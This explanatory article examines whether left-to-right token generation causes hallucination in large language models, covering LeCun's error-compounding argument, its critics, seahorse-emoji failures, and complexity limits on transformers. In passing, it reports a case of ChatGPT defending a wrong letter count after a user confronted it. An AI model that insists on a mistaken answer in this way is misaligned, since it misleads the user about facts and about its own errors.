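# Left-to-right text generation as a cause of hallucination in large language models, and the proposed remedies

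## How a language model writes, and the claim that this makes it hallucinate

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train it on a very large body of writing and then adapt it to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These systems sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, a failure known as hallucination. Researchers have proposed many causes, and one is the way the model writes. It produces its answer in small pieces, from left to right, and cannot revise what it has already written. It may therefore begin a sentence that has no true ending, and then end it falsely. Researchers disagree about how much hallucination arises this way.

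### Tokens, probabilities and choice

The small pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the blog post *interpreting GPT* examines, has 50,257. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* shows a paragraph about the music of Thelonious Monk tokenized by Meta's Llama-2. "Angular" and "melodic" stay whole, while "improvisations" becomes "impro", "vis" and "ations".

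The text so far, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written, is the prefix. The model turns each token of the prefix into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them in the light of the tokens that came earlier. At the top of the stack, the model compares the list at the last position with every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

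P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The formula divides all the probability among the tokens in the vocabulary, and every token gets some. It has no result that means "none of these fits", so a model can express doubt only in the words it writes.

The program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the whole computation again. The usual name for this repetition is autoregressive generation (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* stresses, only the text passes from one step to the next. Programs do store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the prefix.

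There are two basic ways to pick the next token. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.20 (the figures are invented, and each name counts as one token). Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so it writes "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "Sydney" in one answer out of five, even though the right city has the highest probability. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities, controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two cities' probabilities, raising it from 3.75 to about 14.

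Greedy choice avoids randomly drawing an improbable token, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy choice writes A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, though starting with B would have given 0.36.

The probabilities come from training, and the basic method is teacher forcing. The training program has the model predict each token of a real text from the true tokens before it, then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log P(true next token) over all positions. If the model would have written "Sydney" where the text has "Canberra", the program penalises that prediction but continues with "Canberra", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In use, however, the prefix soon consists largely of the model's own output, including its errors.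 Later stages of training narrow this gap between training and use by rewarding the model for whole answers that it wrote itself.

### What counts as a hallucination

In older work on translation and summarising, "hallucination" meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the source text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) widens the term to cover systems that answer questions on any subject, and describes two main types. Factuality hallucinations contradict real-world facts or are unsupported by them. One of the survey's examples is an answer that says building the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, a supplied document or the answer's own earlier steps, as when a solution correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes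 that *x* = 3. Here the word means fluent output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported, which covers most of both types.

For the left-to-right explanation, it matters more whether an error comes from missing knowledge or is one the same model can recognise. If a minor poet's birthday was not in a model's training data, the model will get it wrong in whatever order it writes the sentence, unless it declines to answer. But almost any current model will say no when asked separately whether 8 divided by 2 is 3. If it wrote 3 in the middle of a solution, something about the writing process led to the error, and the order of writing is a possible cause. The later section on experiments in which models defend their own wrong first answer covers the clearest cases.

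In practice, errors caused by missing ability are hard to distinguish from errors caused by an inability to go back. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, problems it had got wrong, together with its wrong solutions. The model corrected 16.9% of them when told only that the answer was incorrect, 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspect tokens, and 20.3% when the marking was perfect. About four in five errors therefore remained even when the model had a second attempt and was shown where the fault lay. That looks more like missing ability than an inability to go back. But the wrong solution was still in the prefix, and it may have made the model more likely to repeat it.

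### The explanation in four premises

Written out, the explanation runs as follows.

1. A model does not revise tokens once it has written them.
2. It chooses each token without adequate regard to whether the text can be completed truthfully from there.
3. It therefore sometimes reaches a dead end: a prefix that no true and fluent continuation can complete without retracting something.
4. At a dead end, it favours a fluent false continuation over stopping or retracting.

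If a model begins its answer with "Yes, because" when the correct answer is no, any reason it gives next will be false or won't support the answer. The honest continuation is "in fact, no", but those words seldom follow "Yes, because" in ordinary prose, since people usually correct their drafts before anyone else reads them. A model trained to imitate finished prose will therefore assign most of the probability to continuations that give a reason.

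Only the first premise is true by construction, and it is weaker than it looks because an autoregressive model cannot delete what it has written but can still write that it was wrong. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of the "wait, let me correct that" figure in machine prose, argues that such corrections help when something concrete backs them, such as a calculation's result or a retrieved fact, and that merely appearing to reconsider can make answers worse.

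Models also correct themselves without prompting from the user. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to push it off topic. They collected 146 episodes in which the model interrupted itself with words like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Internal features associated with self-correction were more active than usual during the off-topic text, before any words of correction appeared. The researchers selected successful episodes for this analysis, so it does not show how often a model recovers, but the episodes do show that the fourth premise does not always hold.

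The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and especially on the word "adequate". A model following the procedure above could still work out where the sentence is heading while computing the current token. Whether models do this, and how well, is an empirical question.

### A strong form and a weak form

Some hold that this mechanism is the main cause of hallucination and that it is built into the architecture. The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", that they "cannot be made factual", and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slides show a tree of all possible token sequences, with a small subtree of correct answers inside it. Each token carries some risk of falling outside the subtree, and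 LeCun concludes that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. The next section examines this argument. LeCun was still making the case at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Borrill argues that models hallucinate because they commit each token forward in time with no "reflecting phase", a step that would check the result before it becomes final. Borrill finds the same flaw in cloud storage that silently overwrites files and in patients with Korsakoff syndrome, who fill gaps in memory with invented events. The comparison is suggestive, but it is an analogy, and Borrill does not measure how many hallucinations a reflecting phase would prevent.

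In the weak form of the claim, left-to-right commitment is one cause of hallucination among several. The survey by Huang and colleagues takes this kind of view, sorting the sources of hallucination into data, training and inference (the stage at which a finished model writes). On such an account, a model may repeat a falsehood from its training text or guess because its training favoured guessing, and neither need depend on the order in which it writes. A later section covers whether models would still hallucinate if they did not write left to right.

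The strong form makes two claims, that left-to-right generation is a major cause of hallucination and that this cause is built into the architecture. Either can be true without the other. A cause built into the architecture may be minor, and a major cause in one generation of models may fade in the next if training teaches models to look ahead or to retract what they have written. If the strong form is right, hallucination should stay high until someone changes how models generate text, and then fall a long way. If the weak form is right, many different remedies should each help somewhat.

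### The seahorse emoji

A case from 2025 illustrates both the explanation and its limits. Unicode, the standard that defines which emoji exist, has no seahorse. Yet when users asked chatbots whether there was one, the chatbots often answered yes and then produced a series of wrong emoji. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first known post about this to October 2024 and the peak of discussion to a year later. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects examples. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave a unicorn, corrected itself with an "oops", and then gave a dragon. In another, it gave a unicorn as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER". Claude Sonnet 4 produced a unicorn and then a wave, corrected itself both times, and ended by stating that the seahorse emoji was definitely in the standard set.

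Theia Vogel used the logit lens to look for the reason inside models in a 2025 post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* The logit lens takes the model's internal state at an earlier layer and applies the readout that normally comes only after the last one, which shows which tokens that state would favour (*Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, Oliver's Notes). Vogel found that in the late layers the model assembles a state that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji", according to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026).

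For a fish or a horse, that kind of state leads to the right emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why it fails for a seahorse. The final step compares the state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. There is no token for a seahorse emoji, so the program picks the closest match, such as a fish. Once the fish is in the prefix, the model processes it as a fish in the next round of computation and writes that this was a mistake.

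The first three premises fit the seahorse emoji example well. Once the model has written an emoji of the wrong animal, it can't delete it and can only add more text. It writes "Yes, the seahorse emoji is" without checking whether that emoji exists. After that, it can continue truthfully only by taking back the "yes".

The emoji case fits the fourth premise less closely. The model does choose a false symbol over stopping, but it then retracts the symbol, which it should be reluctant to do under the premise. It usually doesn't retract the claim that the emoji exists, so it tries again and fails in the same way. According to Know Your Meme's summary of his theory, Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen suggests that the corrections are themselves just likely text, since statements followed by corrections are common in the training data. Some conversations that users posted did end with the model writing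 that there is no such emoji. By contrast, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter e in a word and then defended its count.

The larger difficulty is that the answer was false from its first word. If the user had asked for only a yes or no, the model would still have hallucinated, without reaching any dead end. "There is a seahorse emoji in Unicode" is a false claim about the world, so Spicker cannot be entirely right that the models' knowledge of the world is correct here and only the output vocabulary falls short. Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that the training data may contain the false belief because many people share it, or that models may generalise from the other sea creatures that do have emoji. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse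 emoji in 2018.

Left-to-right writing explains the loop, but the "yes" that started it came from a false belief. Better lookahead might still have helped, because a model that tried out the symbol before answering would have had some evidence that it was missing. But knowing the fact was enough to avoid the error. When Tangermann put the same question to Google Search's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, it answered no and added that many people falsely remember such an emoji. AI Mode may have had web pages on the subject to draw on.

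## The argument that errors compound with length

LeCun's case against autoregressive models rests on one line of algebra. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of the Harvard talk, lets *e* stand for the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The derivation uses the tree of correct answers on LeCun's slides. A text is in the tree if at least one correct answer begins with it. To produce a correct answer, the model must stay in the tree at every token. Each token has some probability of staying in the tree, given that all earlier tokens did, and the probability of a correct answer is the product of these *n* conditional probabilities. If each equals 1 − *e*, the product is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

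At *e* = 0.01, about 13% of 200-token answers are correct, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. The chance of a correct answer halves every 69 tokens, which is a few sentences. At *e* = 0.001, it halves every 693 tokens. To get 90% of 1,000-token answers right, a model would need an *e* of about 0.0001.

Critics accept the algebra but dispute whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the argument's assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The Harvard slide mentions none of these assumptions. By the New York University seminar of September 2025, LeCun had added the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land.

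### A constant error rate

Some tokens carry much more risk than others. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", nearly all the danger lies in the last word. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore give *k* "key" tokens one error rate and the remaining *n* − *k* tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ · (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If *e*_non is close to zero, reliability depends on the number of key tokens. If that number levels off as a text grows, the risk of error levels off too. If it grows like the logarithm of the length *n*, the chance of a correct answer falls as a power of *n*, which is much slower than exponential decay.

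Uneven risk alone does not slow the decay. If all the risk in the 200-token answer, with its two expected errors, falls on 18 key tokens (9% of the text), each key token has an error rate of 0.11 and the answer is correct 12% of the time, slightly less often than before. The gentler curves come from also assuming that key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They rely most on a measurement showing that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share were the same at every length, the decay would again be exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

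### Independence

Errors also cluster by question. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs at a rate of 0.02 per token on the other half. Its average rate is 0.01, but it gets 51% of its 200-token answers right, instead of the 13% it would get if the rate were 0.01 on every question. As answers grow longer, the share of correct ones approaches 50% rather than zero.

In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun blamed hallucination on autoregressive prediction but called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He said developers could fine-tune a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, and it would still fail on the long tail of unusual prompts. This may well be true, but it concerns which questions a model gets wrong and doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

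Errors within a single answer also affect one another. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an arithmetic answer more accurately when the earlier digits were right, even though the last digit does not depend on them mathematically. The formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ still holds, because it uses only the risk of an error at each token given that all earlier tokens were correct. But the effect does change how likely a model is to recover after a mistake.

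### Recovery

In the formula, a text that has left the tree can never return. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption by defining success with a distance from the correct text that later tokens can never reduce. Real models sometimes recover. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In one run the model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, while in others it accepted the false premise. This was an informal test of one sentence, but it shows that the chance of recovery can be above zero and below one.

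Miranda suggests modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. Say that at each token a text on track goes off with probability 0.01, and a text off track returns with probability 0.09 (both figures are invented). If *p*ₜ is the probability of being on track after *t* tokens, then

*p*ₜ₊₁ = 0.99 *p*ₜ + 0.09 (1 − *p*ₜ)

In the long run *p* settles at the value that makes the two sides equal, which is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 90%. A text that starts on track approaches this level quickly, following *p*ₙ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

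| Tokens | Never went wrong | On track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

After a few dozen tokens, the last column depends on the ratio of the two rates and hardly on length. With a recovery rate of 0.001, the long-run figure would be 9%, and with no recovery the chain reduces to LeCun's formula.

Both columns describe the same texts. At 200 tokens, about 85% of the texts that are on track contain an earlier error, and whether that matters depends on the kind of text. One invalid step ruins a finished proof, so the whole proof needs to be free of errors. The rough work before it can contain errors, because a model that detects a bad step and redoes it can still deliver a valid proof. An essay can still be good with a weak paragraph, so the share of the text that is on track is a fairer measure for essays.

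An error matters more in a list of facts than in an essay, because a false item stays in the list even if the model then returns to true ones. With the rates above, about one item in ten would be false whatever the list's length, and a long list with no false items would be very rare. The two-state chain treats moving on from an error and retracting it as the same event, but only a retraction removes a hallucination.

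### The older theory of imitation learning

Researchers worried about compounding errors long before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Teacher forcing is the same method applied to text. If a program trained this way is driving a car, a small steering error can take it to a part of the road that the recordings do not cover, where further errors are more likely.

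Ross and Bagnell calculated in 2010 how much damage this can do, as Foster, Block and Misra recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Suppose a task has *H* steps, and the program errs with probability ε at each step while on the expert's route. In the worst case, an error ruins every remaining step. The expected loss is then about ε(*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1), or roughly ε*H*²/2, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. This quadratic growth can occur even in a problem with only three possible situations. If a single error can be corrected with little added loss, a program that can consult the expert during training can reduce the growth to linear.

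Foster and colleagues then showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than this bound suggests. They assumed that the program scores its predictions with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the loss is then at most

8*R* · ln(2|Π|/δ) / *N*

where *R* is the largest reward a whole attempt can earn, |Π| the number of candidate models, *N* the number of demonstrations and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If an answer earns 1 for being right and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1 and length drops out of the bound, provided that the same network serves every position. For an expert whose choices vary at random, as a writer's do, the guarantee improves more slowly with extra demonstrations but still does not depend on length.

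This result is compatible with LeCun's algebra. If the chance that an error will spoil the answer has an upper limit that does not depend on length, the error rate per token must fall as the demonstrations get longer. Training on long texts can therefore lower *e*, which is not a fixed property of left-to-right generation. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitating models did no worse on longer tasks. Length also made little difference in a simplified test on text, though the results were less clear.

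But no real model can match the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that one can, and compare the model that training selects with the best one available in the same family. They prove that next-token training can select a model whose error exceeds the best one's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. Changing the loss can keep the growth close to proportional, but no loss that adds up scores for single tokens can do better. Another statistical method avoids the growth but needs too much computation to be practical. The better model in this comparison also writes from left to right, so the extra error comes from how training chooses among models, not from the order of generation. The section on training experiments discusses this distinction.

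### Measurements of success against length

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how errors accumulate with length in text from GPT-2-era models. More recent experiments mostly count length in task steps, because a program can check each step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it was given a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the error-free share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

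To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. For these large models, length alone did little harm up to that point, but earlier errors made later ones more likely.

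Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If an error were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

On some tasks, accuracy falls more sharply with length than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays close to perfect up to a certain length, then drops to zero faster than exponentially. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four tasks and compared how well three curves fitted the results. Exponential decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But on a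 task that required following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time at four steps and only 20% of the time at eight.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, compares AI agents' success on tasks with the time humans need for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per human minute fitted METR's results reasonably well. If the risk were constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's own figures, it is between a quarter and a sixth.

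Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve in which the risk could change over time, and found that it fell as tasks went on, for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether risk falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces the same apparent decline, much as the mixture of known and unknown questions did above. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations and found no evidence that risk falls within a task. For five of the strongest models in one data release it seemed to rise, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. These agents can also test and correct their work as they go, so their risk per minute of human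 work is weak evidence about the risk per token.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun answered the objection that better models make fewer errors by writing that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces his posts. If a model can't recover from errors, his claim is true for any fixed *e* above zero. But at one error in 10,000 tokens, the chance of an error-free answer would not fall to half until about 6,900 tokens. Most answers are shorter than that, so the formula no longer implies that an ordinary answer will probably contain an error.

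Another objection is that the chance of error can fall partway through a text. Arbuzov and colleagues credit this point to the writer Gwern, who noted that models working through a problem in writing sometimes correct a wrong answer. In the podcast interview, LeCun called such reasoning "very, very primitive", because a model spends the same amount of computation on every token however hard the question is. But a model can write more tokens for a harder question, and doing so helped a great deal in the running-total task. A later section covers LeCun's preferred remedy, a system that plans its answer before putting it into words.

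### Slips and failures of foresight

According to the compounding argument, every token is another chance for an error. This fits what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out a plan the model already has. For example, a model has more chances to get a digit wrong when adding 200 numbers than when adding ten.

A model that begins "Yes, because" when the answer is no makes a different kind of mistake, leaving LeCun's tree of correct answers at the first token. The formula includes this error but doesn't explain it. An explanation would have to address what the model could work out, at that point, about how the sentence might end. Length has little to do with the error, since this opening is as damaging to a ten-word answer as to a thousand-word one. Greedy decoding prevents random slips, but it would not prevent this error if "Yes" was the most probable token.

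LeCun addresses foresight separately in the Harvard slides, where he says that language models "can't plan their answer". That claim does not depend on whether errors compound.

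## What a next-token predictor can and cannot know about the future

A perfect next-token predictor takes account of what could come later in the text, because its probability for the next token already depends on every way the text could end.

### The chain rule

Any probability distribution over whole texts splits into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

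This is the chain rule of probability, and *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, places it at the heart of next-token prediction. It holds for every distribution, however people came to write the texts. Each factor is a ratio of two sums:

P(*a* | prefix) = (total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix and then *a*) / (total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix)

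*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses this ratio to recover next-token probabilities from a compression method. An earlier technique estimated each probability from partial compressions, which risked a new error at every token. Taking all the probabilities from one distribution over complete outputs introduces the error only once.

If a model exactly matches a distribution containing only true texts that retract nothing, it never begins an answer with "Yes, because" when the correct answer is no, since none of those texts does. Every token such a model gives a probability above zero can be continued into a complete true text, so neither sampling nor greedy choice can leave it without a true way to finish. A real model's formula cannot produce a probability of exactly zero, but it can produce one arbitrarily close to zero.

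A perfect predictor of ordinary human writing would still produce falsehoods, because people write them. If 5% of the texts that follow some question are false, 5% of the answers sampled from the predictor will be false. The order of writing doesn't affect this rate, so a program that drew whole texts at once from the same distribution, or wrote them from the last word to the first, would be wrong equally often.

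Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument the "chain-rule-of-probability defense". They accept it, but point out that it concerns what a model can represent and leaves open what the model will learn in training. Still, the argument rules out one version of the left-to-right explanation, because splitting text into tokens does not by itself make a model choose tokens without adequate regard to how the text can end. That requires a further cause, such as an imperfect model, too little computation per token, or a decoding rule that departs from the model's probabilities.

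### What the decoding rule changes

Suppose a user asks whether there is a seahorse emoji, and a model spreads its probability over three answers (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No, there isn't." | 0.3 |
| "No, Unicode has none." | 0.3 |
| "Yes, there is." | 0.4 |

As in the earlier example with tokens A and B, greedy choice misses the most probable text. It opens with "No", which has a total probability of 0.6 divided between two wordings, although the most probable whole answer is "Yes, there is". Greedy choice gives the true answer here because the emoji does not exist. If it did exist, the same probabilities would make greedy choice write a falsehood, while the most probable text would be true.

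Greedy decoding can also produce a false answer from a model that gives most of its probability to true ones. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.28 to a true text with opening A, 0.32 to a false text with opening A, and 0.40 to a true text with opening B. True texts have 68% of the probability, but greedy decoding always produces the false one, because it chooses opening A (0.60 against 0.40) and then the more likely ending.

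In that case, sampling would be right 68% of the time. In the emoji example, the model writes "No" in 60% of answers and then picks each of the two wordings half the time, so each appears in 30% of answers. Sampling one token at a time therefore produces every text at the right rate without comparing whole texts. This is exact only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of one half, token-by-token sampling writes "Yes" 31% of the time, whereas sharpening the probabilities of the three whole answers in the same way would give 47%. Applying a low temperature to single tokens therefore favours openings with many possible endings.

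Searching for the most probable whole text is not a simple remedy. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that this search can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. The resulting text may also be poor. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) reproduces a model's continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes, generated using beam search (covered in a later section) with 32 candidate texts. The continuation ends up repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. A text can be probable because it is repetitive or because it states a popular misconception.

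### Too many futures to add up

The sums in the chain rule have a term for every possible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to continue a text by ten tokens. Even a simple question about the future can require such a sum. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) explains that finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" requires summing over all the sequences that end that way. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) describes such questions as NP-hard in general, which means they are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

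A model therefore has to find the right next-token probability by some shortcut, and often there is one. For example, a model that has stored the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital can complete the sentence correctly without examining 10⁴⁷ continuations.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that for some kinds of text there is no adequate shortcut, provided that a standard conjecture holds. Their example uses logical formulas such as

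(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

A solution sets each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that both brackets are true. The string 1101 is a solution because A₁ = 1 satisfies both. We can imagine a collection of texts that each consist of a formula followed by one of its solutions. To check whether a text belongs to the collection, we only need to substitute the digits and evaluate the brackets.

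Writing such a text from left to right is much harder. After the formula, a model can correctly write 1 only if some solution begins with 1, and finding that out can be as hard as solving the formula. To prove this, Lin and colleagues convert any formula into a related one that always has a solution, but has one beginning with 1 only if the original formula can be solved. A model with the right probabilities for that first digit could therefore be used to determine whether any given formula has a solution. If a model wrongly writes 1, no later digits can make the text correct.

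The conjecture is that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that no fast program can solve every problem in NP, even with a stored set of hints for each input length, if the size of the hints grows only polynomially with that length (like *n*² or *n*³, not 2ⁿ). A model's trained parameters are hints of this kind. If the conjecture is true, no amount of data or training will make the probabilities right for all lengths unless the model grows faster than any polynomial. Under the same conjecture, there are distributions for which a model that grows only polynomially cannot approximate even the non-zero probabilities to within a constant factor.

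The theorem shows that limited computation can cause dead ends in text whose correctness is easy to check. But it is a worst-case result, and Lin and colleagues do not know whether it extends to most collections of such text. An invented citation or a wrong birthday involves no search through combinations, so the theorem probably explains few everyday hallucinations.

### What a model can compute in one pass

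Much easier problems can also be too hard if the model has to answer immediately. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the prefix's tokens in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal prove that any problem such a network can solve in one pass belongs to the class of problems called TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the network's arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

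TC⁰ is the class of problems that an office with a great many clerks could solve in a fixed number of rounds of work. In each round, every clerk counts certain results from earlier rounds and reports 1 if the count reaches a set threshold, or 0 otherwise. The number of clerks may grow polynomially with the length of the problem, but the number of rounds stays the same.

Some simple tasks seem to need more rounds as they get longer. One is following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps, which a person can do by taking the swaps one at a time. This is an example of running a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and can change state at each step. Running such machines is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no transformer that answers at once can track the ball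 through lists of every length. Similar conditional limits apply to solving systems of linear equations and to checking whether a series of one-way links leads from one point to another. The flight-route questions in a later section are of this last kind.

Here the left-to-right explanation has solid theoretical support. A model that begins with "Yes" or "No" must choose its answer before writing out any working. If the question needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can carry out, the answer is a guess, and any reasons the model gives afterward are justifications for that guess. But the TC⁰ limit applies to problems of arbitrary length. It doesn't prevent a deep network from following ten swaps, and it has no bearing on questions that can be answered with a stored fact.

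### Why writing out the steps helps

A model makes another pass through its layers for each token it writes. In the cup game, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap and the text stores the result.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer can use one to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The problems it can solve depend on how many tokens it may write for an input of length *n*.

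| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, the class solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Any finite-state machine, including the cup game |
| About *n*² | Whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

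Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. The upper limits in the table apply to standard transformers. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one position uses information from others) and small changes to the usual design. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may also take too much computation to be practical.

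Later surveys report the same pattern. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰ and notes that with a chain of unlimited length they can simulate any Turing machine. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a network with a fixed number of layers can write out intermediate steps to solve serial problems that would otherwise require more layers as the problems grow.

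Intermediate steps have to come before the answer to help a left-to-right model reach it. Lin and colleagues proved a related point about hidden symbols, which a program writes and then removes from the finished text. Hidden symbols at the beginning let a left-to-right model produce kinds of text it otherwise couldn't, while hidden symbols at the end do not expand what it can produce. For example, a program can first write a hidden solution and then write a formula to fit it. A chatbot that receives the formula from a user can't start by choosing the solution, and a chain of thought of polynomial length will not let it solve every such formula unless P equals NP.

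A chain of thought is also written left to right, so the trouble with problems too long for one pass comes from committing to an answer too early. A model can avoid this by writing its reasoning before its answer, but the longer text gives it more places to make a mistake, as in the compounding argument.

### Which results rest on conjectures

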